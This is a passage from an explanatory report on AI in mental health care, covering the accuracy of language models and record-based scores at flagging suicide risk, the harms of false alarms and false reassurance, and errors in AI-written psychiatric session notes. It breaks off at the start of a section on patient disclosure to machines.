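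A general-purpose language model may flag suicide risk at a threshold that nobody chose, and the wording of its instructions can shift that threshold. *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection* (Levkovich and Omar, 2024) reviews a study in which GPT-3.5 rated Reddit posts for suicide risk. When GPT-3.5 was given only instructions, it flagged every at-risk post, and 57% of its flags were correct. When it was also given a few worked examples, 67% of its flags were correct, but it missed 23% of the at-risk posts.

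### How language models rate risk compared with clinicians

Language models don't always rate risk higher than clinicians do, even though developers train them to be cautious. Levkovich and Omar's review covers work in which GPT-4 read short case descriptions. GPT-4 put the chance of a suicide attempt almost exactly where mental health professionals did, but rated suicidal thoughts and mental pain higher than they did. GPT-3.5 underestimated the risk.

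GPT-4 overstated risk more clearly in a study at Brightside, a US company that provides mental health care online. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) used short accounts that new patients had written about their feelings. Of these patients, 140 had reported suicidal thoughts with a plan on a separate questionnaire, and 200 reported no suicidal thoughts at any point in treatment. GPT-4 and six senior clinicians read each account and predicted whether the patient would report a plan, then predicted again after learning whether the patient had ever attempted suicide.

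| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, patient's account only | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Clinicians' average, patient's account only | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, with attempt history | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Clinicians' average, with attempt history | 0.59 | 0.86 |

Knowing whether a patient had attempted suicide before improved the clinicians' judgement on both measures. With the same information, GPT-4 flagged far more patients both with and without suicidal thoughts. Among the 200 without suicidal thoughts, its false alarms rose from 59 to 98. Only 14 of those 200 had ever attempted suicide, so at least 25 of the 39 additional false alarms must have involved patients whose text had gained the sentence "I have never attempted suicide before". GPT-4 most likely reacted to the mention of suicide and gave too little weight to the word "never".

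At a 2% base rate, about 3% of GPT-4's flags and about 8% of the clinicians' would be correct when they had the patient's attempt history. Both rates are low, though a clinician would normally know much more about a patient than one paragraph and that history. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because patients sometimes hide suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire for fear of the consequences.

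*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder tendency toward higher risk ratings. The researchers, several of whom work for NeuroFlow, a company whose app includes journaling exercises, had a language model write 125 fictional journal entries. Five clinicians and five OpenAI models then sorted the entries into four levels of risk, and the researchers combined the models' ratings for each entry into one.

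| Level of risk | Clinicians' consensus | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 31 |
| Low | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate | 31 | 34 |
| High | 19 | 20 |

Nearly all of the difference is between ratings of "none" and "low". For 92% of entries, the models agreed with the clinicians on whether someone should intervene. They recommended intervention in 54 cases, compared with the clinicians' 50. A product that responded to any rating above "none" would look much more alarmist than one that responded only to "moderate" or higher, even if both used the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a specificity of only 47% on the decision to intervene, while the newer ones ranged from 87% to 92%.

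In real conversations with young people in crisis, the errors were mostly in the opposite direction. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German text line for people up to age 25. All the users were female, with 25 at each of four risk levels. Four trained psychologists and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, completed the same 16-item suicide risk scale for each person.

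When the model was given only the scale's questions, it recognised 6% of the very-high-risk cases and 5% of the high-risk ones, and it rated about half of the people above low risk as low. With worked examples in the instructions, it recognised 31% of the very-high-risk cases, but it also rated half of the low-risk cases too high. The same model could understate or overstate risk on the same chats, depending on the instructions.

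Some of Mixtral-8x7B's mistakes were basic errors of logic. In one case, its answer stated that the patient had confirmed having a plan for suicide, but also that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. Other mistakes may have come from the set-up. For each item, the software gave the model only the five passages it ranked as most relevant. The very-high-risk users had written a median of 370 messages, so much of the evidence may never have reached the model. Mixtral-8x7B is also old and fairly small, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

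The most recent comparison does not establish whether models overstate or understate risk. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and turned each person's answers into a short case description. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet then rated the severity of each case. Their ratings matched the person's own in 80% and 78% of the suicide and self-harm cases, respectively, 88% and 86% of the partner violence cases, and 83% and 79% of the substance misuse cases.

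Agreement was therefore lowest for suicide, though for Claude it was only one point lower than for substance misuse. Vowels and colleagues don't report whether the models rated the risk higher or lower when they disagreed with the person who had experienced it, and a person's memory of how much danger they were in is a different standard from a clinician's judgement. Both models also identified the type of risk in every case, but every description contained one of the three risks, so the test couldn't show whether the models would raise a false alarm about someone who was safe.

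### Scores computed from health records

Risk scores built from medical records usually estimate the chance of suicide or self-harm within a set period, both of which are far rarer than suicidal thoughts.

The best-known example in routine use is REACH VET, a programme of the US Veterans Health Administration. Each month since 2017, a statistical model has estimated every patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days from data such as diagnoses, past attempts, medication and hospital visits. The programme classes the top 0.1% as high risk. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, a coordinator then notifies the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient, often to offer a safety plan or closer follow-up.

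Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated the model's risk scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model put 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients in the high-risk group, and 3.4 of them died by suicide within 30 days. That is a positive predictive value of 0.054%, or one death for roughly every 1,850 people flagged. About 179 patients died by suicide each month, and 98.1% of these deaths occurred outside the high-risk group.

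The model does find people in greater danger, since the flagged group's suicide rate was 19 times that of everyone else. Its PPV was bound to be low, because the top group contains more than 6,000 patients and would have had a PPV below 3% even if it had included all 179 people who died by suicide. The model looks more useful when suicide attempts are counted. Within the month, 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it, although 85.5% of these attempts and deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. The Veterans Health Administration was already working on a more accurate version when Harris and colleagues published their results.

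REACH VET is typical of such models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and a specificity of 95%. On average, 0.7% of patients in those studies died by suicide within a year. At that rate, 6% of the flags are correct. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, 17% of the flags were correct.

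Case-control studies, which selected patients who had already harmed themselves and compared them with patients who hadn't, had a pooled sensitivity for self-harm of 82%, against 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Headlines about highly accurate suicide prediction may partly reflect the case-control design. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

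They also worked out how one model would perform in different populations. The calculation uses the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a flag appears for people who go on to have the outcome than for people who don't:

$$LR^{+} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp}, \qquad \frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = LR^{+} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second equation is the PPV formula rewritten as odds. A ratio of 10 is about the best that the combined studies achieved. With that ratio, 0.1% of flags would be correct for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide after a hospital stay for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm after such a stay. The last figure overstates how useful a flag would be to a hospital, which mostly needs to know about the next few days or weeks. The base rate is lower over a shorter period, so the PPV is too.

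Supporters of these scores reply that money for intensive care is limited and services must decide who gets it. Spittal and colleagues cite one US study in which the top 5% of mental health outpatients by score accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. They also cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective even with a test that caught only 17% of cases, as long as its specificity was 95%. They answer that more than half of those who die would still get no extra care, and that treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning help people after self-harm without prior sorting by risk. This argument is strong where a service can offer the treatment to everyone, but weaker for a health system with six million patients and a few thousand places for outreach, which will have to choose people somehow.

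### Who gets the false alarms

An average over all patients can hide large differences between groups. Harris and colleagues looked separately at veterans who had recently been in contact with the police, courts or prisons. These veterans made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of the high-risk group, so the model flagged them about 15 times as often as patients in general. Their suicide rate, about 2.4 times the average, would not justify that difference, but their combined rate of attempts and deaths was about 10 times the average, which justifies much more of it. Whether the model treats them unfairly therefore depends on which outcome the programme is meant to prevent.

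A model learns from the care that clinicians have recorded, so it will probably also be less accurate for ethnic groups who get less care or whose distress clinicians misread. Even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same for every group, a larger share of its flags would be wrong in groups with a lower base rate. With a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, about 16% of flags are correct in a group with a base rate of 2%, but only 4% in a group with a base rate of 0.5%. Harris and colleagues did not break down REACH VET's accuracy by ethnicity, and Lee and colleagues say that a model like theirs should be checked for bias before clinicians use it.

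Errors in the record also carry over into the risk score. If an AI scribe's note includes suicidal thoughts that the patient never voiced, a model that reads the note may count them as a risk factor.

### False reassurance from a low score

A risk score can also harm the patients it doesn't flag. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues combined, 99% of patients with a low score did not die by suicide. This is weak reassurance because the base rate was 0.7%, so a program that called every patient low risk would do as well. In the pooled figures, a low score reduces the estimated chance of suicide from 0.7% to about 0.4%, which should hardly change how a clinician treats anyone.

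Shukla and colleagues report that 98.7% of the chats their classifier did not flag contained no suicidal thoughts. They wrongly conclude from this that users with such thoughts "were not disregarded", although the classifier missed 1,799 chats that contained them. Harris and colleagues more carefully call patients outside the top 0.1% "lower risk" instead of "low risk", because many of them are in considerable danger.

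A clinician who trusts a low score may ask fewer questions, and software can make a wrong answer look more certain than it is. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4 answered "no" with high confidence for 17 of the 140 patients who had a suicide plan, while the clinicians did so for an average of 5. In the krisenchat study, Mixtral gave almost identical answers when the researchers repeated a question 30 times at the model's most predictable setting, and it was consistently wrong about most of the people in greatest danger. Someone who checks an answer by asking again would mistake that consistency for reliability.

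These studies measured the software's accuracy, not how far clinicians defer to it. Spittal and colleagues report that patients in the UK and Australia already complain of impersonal tick-box assessments, and that some services worry more about blame than about the quality of care. Such services may be tempted to defer to a computed score, treating it as another box to tick. Clinicians may also find a low score easy to believe, because the NCISH figures show that they already rate most patients who go on to die by suicide as low risk.

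### What a false alarm does to the person

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on the action that follows it. At Supportiv, most wrong flags probably did no harm to users, because the moderator read the chat, saw no cause for concern and carried on. In confirmed cases, the moderator asked whether the person wanted to kill themselves right now and, if the answer was unclear, whether they could commit to staying safe for 24 hours. If the person said yes to the first question or would not make that commitment, the service removed them from the group chat and sent them to a page of crisis lines.

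The second question closely resembles the one NHS England advises against. A person with long-standing suicidal thoughts but no intention of acting on them might honestly decline to promise anything, and would then lose the group they had come to for support. Shukla and colleagues did not measure how the people they removed felt afterwards.

Other designs also end the conversation. Vowels and colleagues built a chatbot in which a second model monitors for danger and, if it detects any, switches the user to structured risk questions. If the answers clearly indicate risk, the system shows contact details and ends the chat. This could be right in an emergency, but someone with milder suicidal thoughts would lose support for answering honestly.

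The most serious consequences arise outside the chat. In a police welfare check, officers visit a person's home to see whether they are safe. They may arrive at night, in front of family or neighbours, and the visit can turn dangerous if the person is frightened, psychotic or has had bad experiences with the police. Involuntary admission takes away a person's freedom, and they may lose wages or temporarily lose care of their children. The admission also goes on their medical record. Psychiatric hospital stays were among the inputs to the original REACH VET model, so an unnecessary admission could raise a patient's later scores and make another false alarm more likely.

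People who have been through a false alarm may trust the next clinician or chatbot less. None of the studies of chat filters and language models described here followed people after a false alarm, so they can't show how often one leads to a police visit, an admission or lasting distrust. A company that counts missed crises but not unneeded responses will keep lowering its threshold for responding, because its data don't show the harm of doing so.

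REACH VET is an exception, because researchers have studied what happened to the patients it flagged, nearly all of whom would have survived the month even if it had not flagged them. According to Harris and colleagues, an earlier evaluation linked the programme to more completed appointments, more safety plans, fewer mental health admissions and emergency visits, and 5% fewer documented suicide attempts. The evaluation found no effect on deaths, but it analysed them over only six months, as Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) point out in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*. A false alarm that leads to a call from the patient's own clinician seems to do little harm on average and may do some good.

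### Alerts from school monitoring software

Some schools use software that scans what pupils write, search for and send on school accounts or devices, and alerts staff to possible signs of suicide or self-harm. The case for it is that pupils may type things they would never say to an adult. The survey of US high school students that McBain and colleagues cite showed that real risk isn't rare among pupils.

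School monitoring software examines what pupils type, and little of that shows real danger. Suppose a school district has 10,000 pupils who each produce 20 documents, searches and messages a week, and that 100 of these 200,000 items show real danger. A filter as accurate as Verily's was on its own test messages would find 99 of them and raise about 1,600 false alarms every week. With the specificity that Verily's filter had on NVIDIA's messages, it would raise about 28,000. An essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, a song lyric or a search made out of concern for a friend could set off an alert.

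The consequences of an alert depend heavily on who receives it. A counsellor who knows the pupil can often settle the matter with a short conversation. If the alert goes to the police at night because no one at the school is available, the same lyric can lead officers to visit the family's home. Pupils also can't easily avoid the software, and an alert may reveal private matters, such as their sexuality, to parents or teachers. If staff find that more than nine in ten alerts are wrong, they may start dismissing them without looking, and will then miss pupils who are at risk.

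### Whether a death outweighs the false alarms

Defenders of low thresholds argue that a death is permanent, while most unnecessary interventions are over within hours. If one flag in eight is correct, as with Verily's filter on the harder messages at a 2% base rate, seven people face an unneeded question for each person who gets help. Few people would object to that ratio, and many would accept a much worse one.

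The argument assumes that responding to a correct flag prevents the death. Often it doesn't, and the threshold rule has to reflect this. If a response prevents only a fraction $e$ of the harm, the rule becomes

$$q > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + e \cdot C_{miss}}$$

Suppose a death is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A response that always prevented the death would be justified if the probability of death without it were at least about 0.1%. If the response prevented only 5% of deaths, that threshold would rise to about 2%. Five percent may be optimistic, because documented suicide attempts fell by that much under REACH VET, but the programme had no measured effect on deaths.

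False alarms can also lead to deaths indirectly. A teenager who mentions a dark mood and then gets a visit from the police may say nothing the next time, when the danger is real. That lost disclosure is part of the harm of the false alarm, and it could make a forceful response to weak evidence more dangerous than a mild one.

A single threshold for every response therefore makes little sense. A chatbot can reasonably ask about suicide at a very low probability, because a question takes a few seconds and, according to NHS England, doesn't give anyone the idea. Giving a crisis number is only slightly more intrusive if it accompanies a proper reply instead of replacing it. Calling the police, who may take a person from their home by force, requires much stronger evidence, which a flag from a filter with a PPV of 0.12 does not provide.

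Asking first also improves the evidence. Suppose a follow-up question identifies 90% of the people at risk and clears 90% of those who aren't, and its errors are unrelated to the filter's. After a flag with a PPV of 0.12, a worrying answer would raise the probability of a real crisis to about 56%. However, the question would wrongly clear one in ten of the people the filter had correctly flagged, and the real proportion could be higher because many people deny suicidal thoughts when asked.

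## Errors in AI-written session notes

Therapists have to record what patients say when asked about suicide, and AI scribes now draft many of these notes. The next clinician may know the patient only through the record, so one wrong line about suicide can affect the patient's care long after the session.

### From the microphone to the record

Suppose a therapist asks a man who has lost his job whether he has had thoughts of suicide, and adds that many people in his position do. He shakes his head and says, "No, not since I was a student. Some mornings I can't see the point of getting up, but it's not like that." A good note would record his past suicidal thoughts, his denial of current ones, and his remark about the mornings, which the therapist may want to come back to.

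| Stage | What could go wrong with this answer |
|---|---|
| Recording | A passing lorry drowns out "No", and the microphone can't pick up the shake of the head |
| Speech recognition | The software drops "not", so the thoughts seem to have continued since he was a student |
| Speaker labels | The therapist's comment about other people's suicidal thoughts appears under the man's name |
| Summary | The language model writes "reports suicidal ideation", or writes "denies suicidal ideation" and leaves out the mornings |
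| Clinician review | The therapist, already late for the next patient, skims the draft and signs it |

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the language model works mainly from the transcript, so any mistake there can carry over into the note and become more serious. The same answer can also lead to opposite errors. One version of the note wrongly records that the man is currently in crisis, and the other hides a possible warning sign.

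### Misheard words and swapped speakers

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced ($S$), dropped ($D$) or added ($I$), and divide by the number of words people actually spoke ($N$):

$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, ran Google's software on recordings of 100 therapy sessions with mostly college-aged patients in the United States. The average error rate was 25%, ranging from 8% to 74% between sessions. In 20 of the sessions, clinicians had marked 97 sentences about harm to oneself or others. The error rate for those sentences averaged 34%, but the median was 16%, because some badly garbled sentences raised the average. In one sentence, a therapist's question about plans to "hurt yourself" was transcribed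 as "dirt yourself". Miner and colleagues concluded that the technology might not be ready for monitoring the safety of individual patients.

Speech recognition has improved since then. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 9.4% for OpenAI's Whisper in six interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Berlin interviews were simulated and in German. The transcript of an average interview, at 2,684 words, still contained about 250 errors.

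Most transcription errors are harmless, but the word error rate gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the". One simulated patient in Berlin said that her relationship had ended five or six months earlier. The software transcribed "months" as "years", and the report no longer linked the break-up to the start of her depression. Another patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a concentration test, but the transcript had only three of the five letters right, which made him look impaired.

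An average also hides differences between speakers. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* cites research arguing that transcription errors fall disproportionately on people with speech disorders, psychiatric symptoms or non-native accents. If so, the software is least reliable for some of the patients mental health services see most often.

A transcript can get every word right and still attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. A swapped label can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding, or the reverse. In therapy, it could also turn a therapist's example into a patient's disclosure. Miner and colleagues took their speaker labels from human transcribers, so their error rates don't measure mistakes in automated labeling.

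### Invented and missing statements

One of the clearest reports of invented suicidal ideation in AI-written notes comes from social work. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools in social care. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company.

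Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* includes one social worker's account of an AI tool that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker caught the mistake before it reached the case note. Other mistakes ended up in records, including wrong names in a child's file and an irrelevant conversation about somebody's cat.

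This evidence comes from interviews, and people can only describe the errors they noticed. It shows that a tool can add suicidal ideation to a record, but not how often this happens, and a product designed for therapy might do better or worse. The published accounts also don't explain how the error arose. The tool could have mistranscribed a word, attached someone else's history to the client, or hallucinated.

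In *One note in three*, a study from general medicine, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one important error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld 12 of 12.

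Some of these errors would be alarming in a psychiatric record. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Notes also listed swelling as denied when the patient had reported it, and recorded planned tests as already done. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but notes from two products recorded that the splint had been applied. A scribe that omits retractions like this could also record a patient's "I wanted to die, well, not literally" as "I wanted to die".

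The figure of one in three depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told one of the models to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115. The lower rate is probably the better guide to serious errors, though even it includes invented names and dates that a scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided.

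Omissions can matter as much as inventions. Fox and colleagues cite a company-affiliated study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The doctors also found that the notes had wrongly left out information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If hallucinations occurred independently at the 1.47% rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

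Clinicians have reported similar dangers. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from users at a large US health system and found that the most significant risks involved medication and treatment. They could not estimate the absolute risk from feedback alone.

### Why psychiatric notes are harder

In *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, an opinion article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Roth and Ayers (2026) argue that small differences in wording matter more in psychiatry. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked and the patient said no, while "Patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anyone asked. A psychiatrist may choose the second wording deliberately, and if an AI scribe swaps one for the other, the sentence still looks ordinary. If nobody mentioned suicide, the scribe will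 probably leave the subject out, even if the psychiatrist had considered the risk and wanted to document that.

A second difficulty is the mental status examination, the part of the note that describes a patient's appearance, mood, speech and thinking. A surgeon may say "abdomen soft" aloud, but few psychiatrists would tell a patient "your eye contact is poor". The scribe therefore has to infer these findings from a transcript, and a later reader will take them for the psychiatrist's own observations. In focus groups for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), one psychiatrist described notes that recorded a patient's mood as euphoric when it wasn't.

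The Charité study measured how much psychiatric content an AI scribe leaves out. Staff and volunteers played patients in six admission interviews. A program built on Whisper and GPT-4 wrote one report on each interview, and the interviewer wrote another. Raters checked both reports against the audio, using a list of about 200 possible facts, such as whether the patient drank alcohol or had visual hallucinations.

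| Average per interview | Interviewer's report | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Facts left out | 6.3 | 33.5 |
| Unsupported facts added | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| F1 score for symptoms and mental state | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The accuracy of 0.78 overstates the program's performance. Most of the listed facts did not apply to any given patient, so an empty report would have scored about 0.7. Judging from the other figures, each interview contained roughly 60 of the listed facts, and the AI report included fewer than half of them. The program did best on family history, where it made no errors. It guessed at disturbances of movement, which a microphone cannot detect, and was often wrong.

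Six simulated interviews are far too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, the program was still in development, and one of the researchers works for its maker. Current scribes may leave out much less, but their accuracy in other branches of medicine does not establish that.

AI can also rewrite a finished note for the patient. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists at a German hospital. They instructed the model to use empathetic, readable language and include only what the note explicitly stated. Three psychiatrists compared 20 randomly chosen notes with their rewritten versions and found 134 errors in the rewrites, or 6.7 per note.

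| Type of error | Errors | Notes affected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 55 | 19 |
| Misread symptoms | 15 | 9 |
| Confusing sentence structure | 15 | 11 |
| Misread psychiatric terms | 14 | 12 |
| Exaggerated emotion | 13 | 7 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations or terms | 12 | 10 |
| Actions or traits given to the wrong person | 10 | 8 |

In one case, the model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which is narrower because suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour. In another, a patient had trouble setting boundaries with her mother, but the model wrote that a father had this trouble. The model also changed psychotherapy to physical therapy, and treated a code for the size of a medicine package as an instruction to take the medicine three times a day.

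GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The psychiatrists' agreement on what counted as an error was also below the recommended minimum (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, against 0.67). Still, these errors arose without any recording or speech recognition, so a perfect transcript would not have prevented them.

### Why review may miss the error

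Companies and employers rely on the clinician to correct the draft before signing it. Imogen Parker (2026), associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, writes in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?* that some social workers in the institute's study spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. She writes that nobody knows how much checking is enough.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented sentences, which a careful reader can find on the page. To notice an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) observes that relying on the clinician's memory brings back part of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. The man's remark about his mornings would be easy to lose this way, since the therapist may have barely registered it during the session.

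Fluent writing makes AI notes harder to check, because a clinician in a hurry will probably be less suspicious of a clear, well-organised note than of a clumsy one. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes highly for comprehensibility and consistency, and somewhat lower for thoroughness and accuracy. Roth and Ayers write that someone who reads the AI draft before forming an opinion may adopt its interpretation, though they say no one has tested this in psychiatric documentation.

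Managers can also leave staff too little time to check the notes by giving them more work. One manager told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one.

A second AI model cannot yet easily replace the clinician's memory as a check on session notes, because it detects omissions poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of using a language model to compare a note with its transcript. They gave the model a flawed note and a clean copy, and measured how reliably it scored the flawed one lower, where 0.5 is chance. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

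### More symptoms recorded, fewer patients treated

Even an accurate note may not help if the clinician gives its contents less attention. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Boston hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. The study matched four groups of visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics: visits with an AI scribe (5,076), visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits from before the scribes arrived.

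Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026) reports that AI-written notes contained more psychiatric symptoms in all six areas measured. Yet 14% of visits with these notes led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17% of other visits. After statistical adjustment, the odds of any of these outcomes were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). With a human scribe, the odds were about the same as without one (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11).

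Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills. The result for human scribes fits this, because it makes it less likely that handing over the typing is enough to reduce treatment. But the study didn't assign AI scribes at random, so it can't show that they caused the difference. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. Doctors who adopted AI scribes early may already have prescribed fewer antidepressants, or may have used the scribe more with patients who had come about something else.

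The extra symptoms are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o estimated them from the text of the notes, so a scribe that records every complaint about tiredness could make a patient look more unwell than a doctor's brief summary would. Fewer interventions aren't necessarily worse. Only 5% of the patients had at least moderate depression on a standard questionnaire, and the study did not track patients' outcomes.

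### How a false entry spreads

Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. If "reports suicidal ideation" gets into the first note, a doctor who reads the third may think three colleagues independently found the same thing. In an emergency department, that could make staff more likely to keep the patient overnight.

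A falsely recorded denial spreads just as easily and could be more dangerous. A clinician who reads "denies suicidal ideation" in several notes may see little reason to ask about it, even if no one ever has.

Many people outside the clinic also use session notes. An insurer may use a note to decide whether to pay for treatment or how much to charge for cover, and a false mention of suicidal ideation could count against the patient. In a custody dispute, the same error could make a parent look unsafe. Parker warns that faulty evidence from AI transcription could enter court proceedings. A later correction may not reach an insurer or lawyer who already has a copy.

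Patients also read their notes, and in the United States they have a legal right to see them immediately. They may spot an error that the clinician missed, but finding one can also damage their trust. A patient who finds an invented crisis in the record may say less at the next session. People who have been in care sometimes return to their files years later to understand what happened to them, so a mistake that never affected treatment can still do harm. The clinician who signed the note is generally responsible for it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

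### Notes written from memory

Supporters of AI scribes reply that clinicians' own notes are also flawed. One psychiatrist in the focus groups, who had tried a scribe in simulated consultations in Dubai, admitted forgetting or delaying notes. Others liked that the draft marked parts of the assessment as not done, which could prompt a clinician to ask about risk. An actor who played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder noticed that psychiatrists who weren't typing spotted her picking at her dress sooner. A clinician who is looking at the patient may also notice a hint of suicidal thoughts that would otherwise be missing from any note.

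One social worker said AI had halved their workload, and others said it captured things they might have forgotten. A study at five US hospitals linked AI scribes to a smaller saving of 16 minutes of documentation a day, a 10% reduction, according to RheumNow, a medical news site.

Most of the direct comparisons that Fox and colleagues cite favour human writers. In one, raters scored the notes of eleven AI products below those of 18 human note-takers on every aspect of quality. In another, by a company that sells an AI scribe, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. If the 20% figure is roughly right, notes written by people are far from a safe standard. In the Charité study, one interviewer wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, but the AI report correctly stated that the patient had not.

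Tests like the Berlin one probably overstate how good human notes are in practice, because the interviewers did not have a full day of patients. A therapist who writes six notes at the end of the day will forget more, and an AI scribe could well do better on most of the note. But the lines about suicide are short, and a therapist who writes them before opening the AI draft would still keep nearly all of the time saved.

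## How AI changes what patients disclose

Even a flawless note contains only what the patient said, and AI can change that too. Someone may tell a machine things they would hide from a clinician, confide in it in place of people who could help, or describe their troubles differently because of its replies. A patient who knows that software is recording the session may also say less. The evidence for these effects is uneven:

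| Effect | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People tell a machine more | Experiments, mostly on how people felt about disclosing | Moderate |
| People tell a chatbot in place of other people | A large experiment on everyday problems; individual cases | Moderate for a small shift in preference, weak for hidden suicidal thoughts |
| Replies shape the account | Experiments on memory and leading questions | Strong outside therapy, untested within it |
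| People say less when software records or monitors them | Small surveys and doctors' impressions; research on why patients hide suicidal thoughts | Weak for recording, moderate for fear of consequences |

### What patients already keep back

Many people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians before chatbots existed. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two US samples of 2,011 and 2,499 people. Of those who had experienced suicidality, 37.8% in one sample and 37.0% in the other had withheld it from their clinician. Among all those who had withheld suicidality, depression, abuse or sexual assault, about seven in ten said they were embarrassed, and more than half said they didn't want to be judged or lectured.

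Patients also commonly conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear what the clinician might do. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal ideation feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary admission to hospital. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at an out-of-state university said she hesitated to be honest with her counsellor because she didn't know the local reporting laws. About a quarter of the young people in *Non-disclosing youth* doubted that a professional would keep the information confidential. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review, adds that some men worry about seeming less masculine.

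A chatbot appears to remove most of these obstacles. It doesn't look shocked, and most users probably assume it can't send anyone to hospital.

### Telling a machine more

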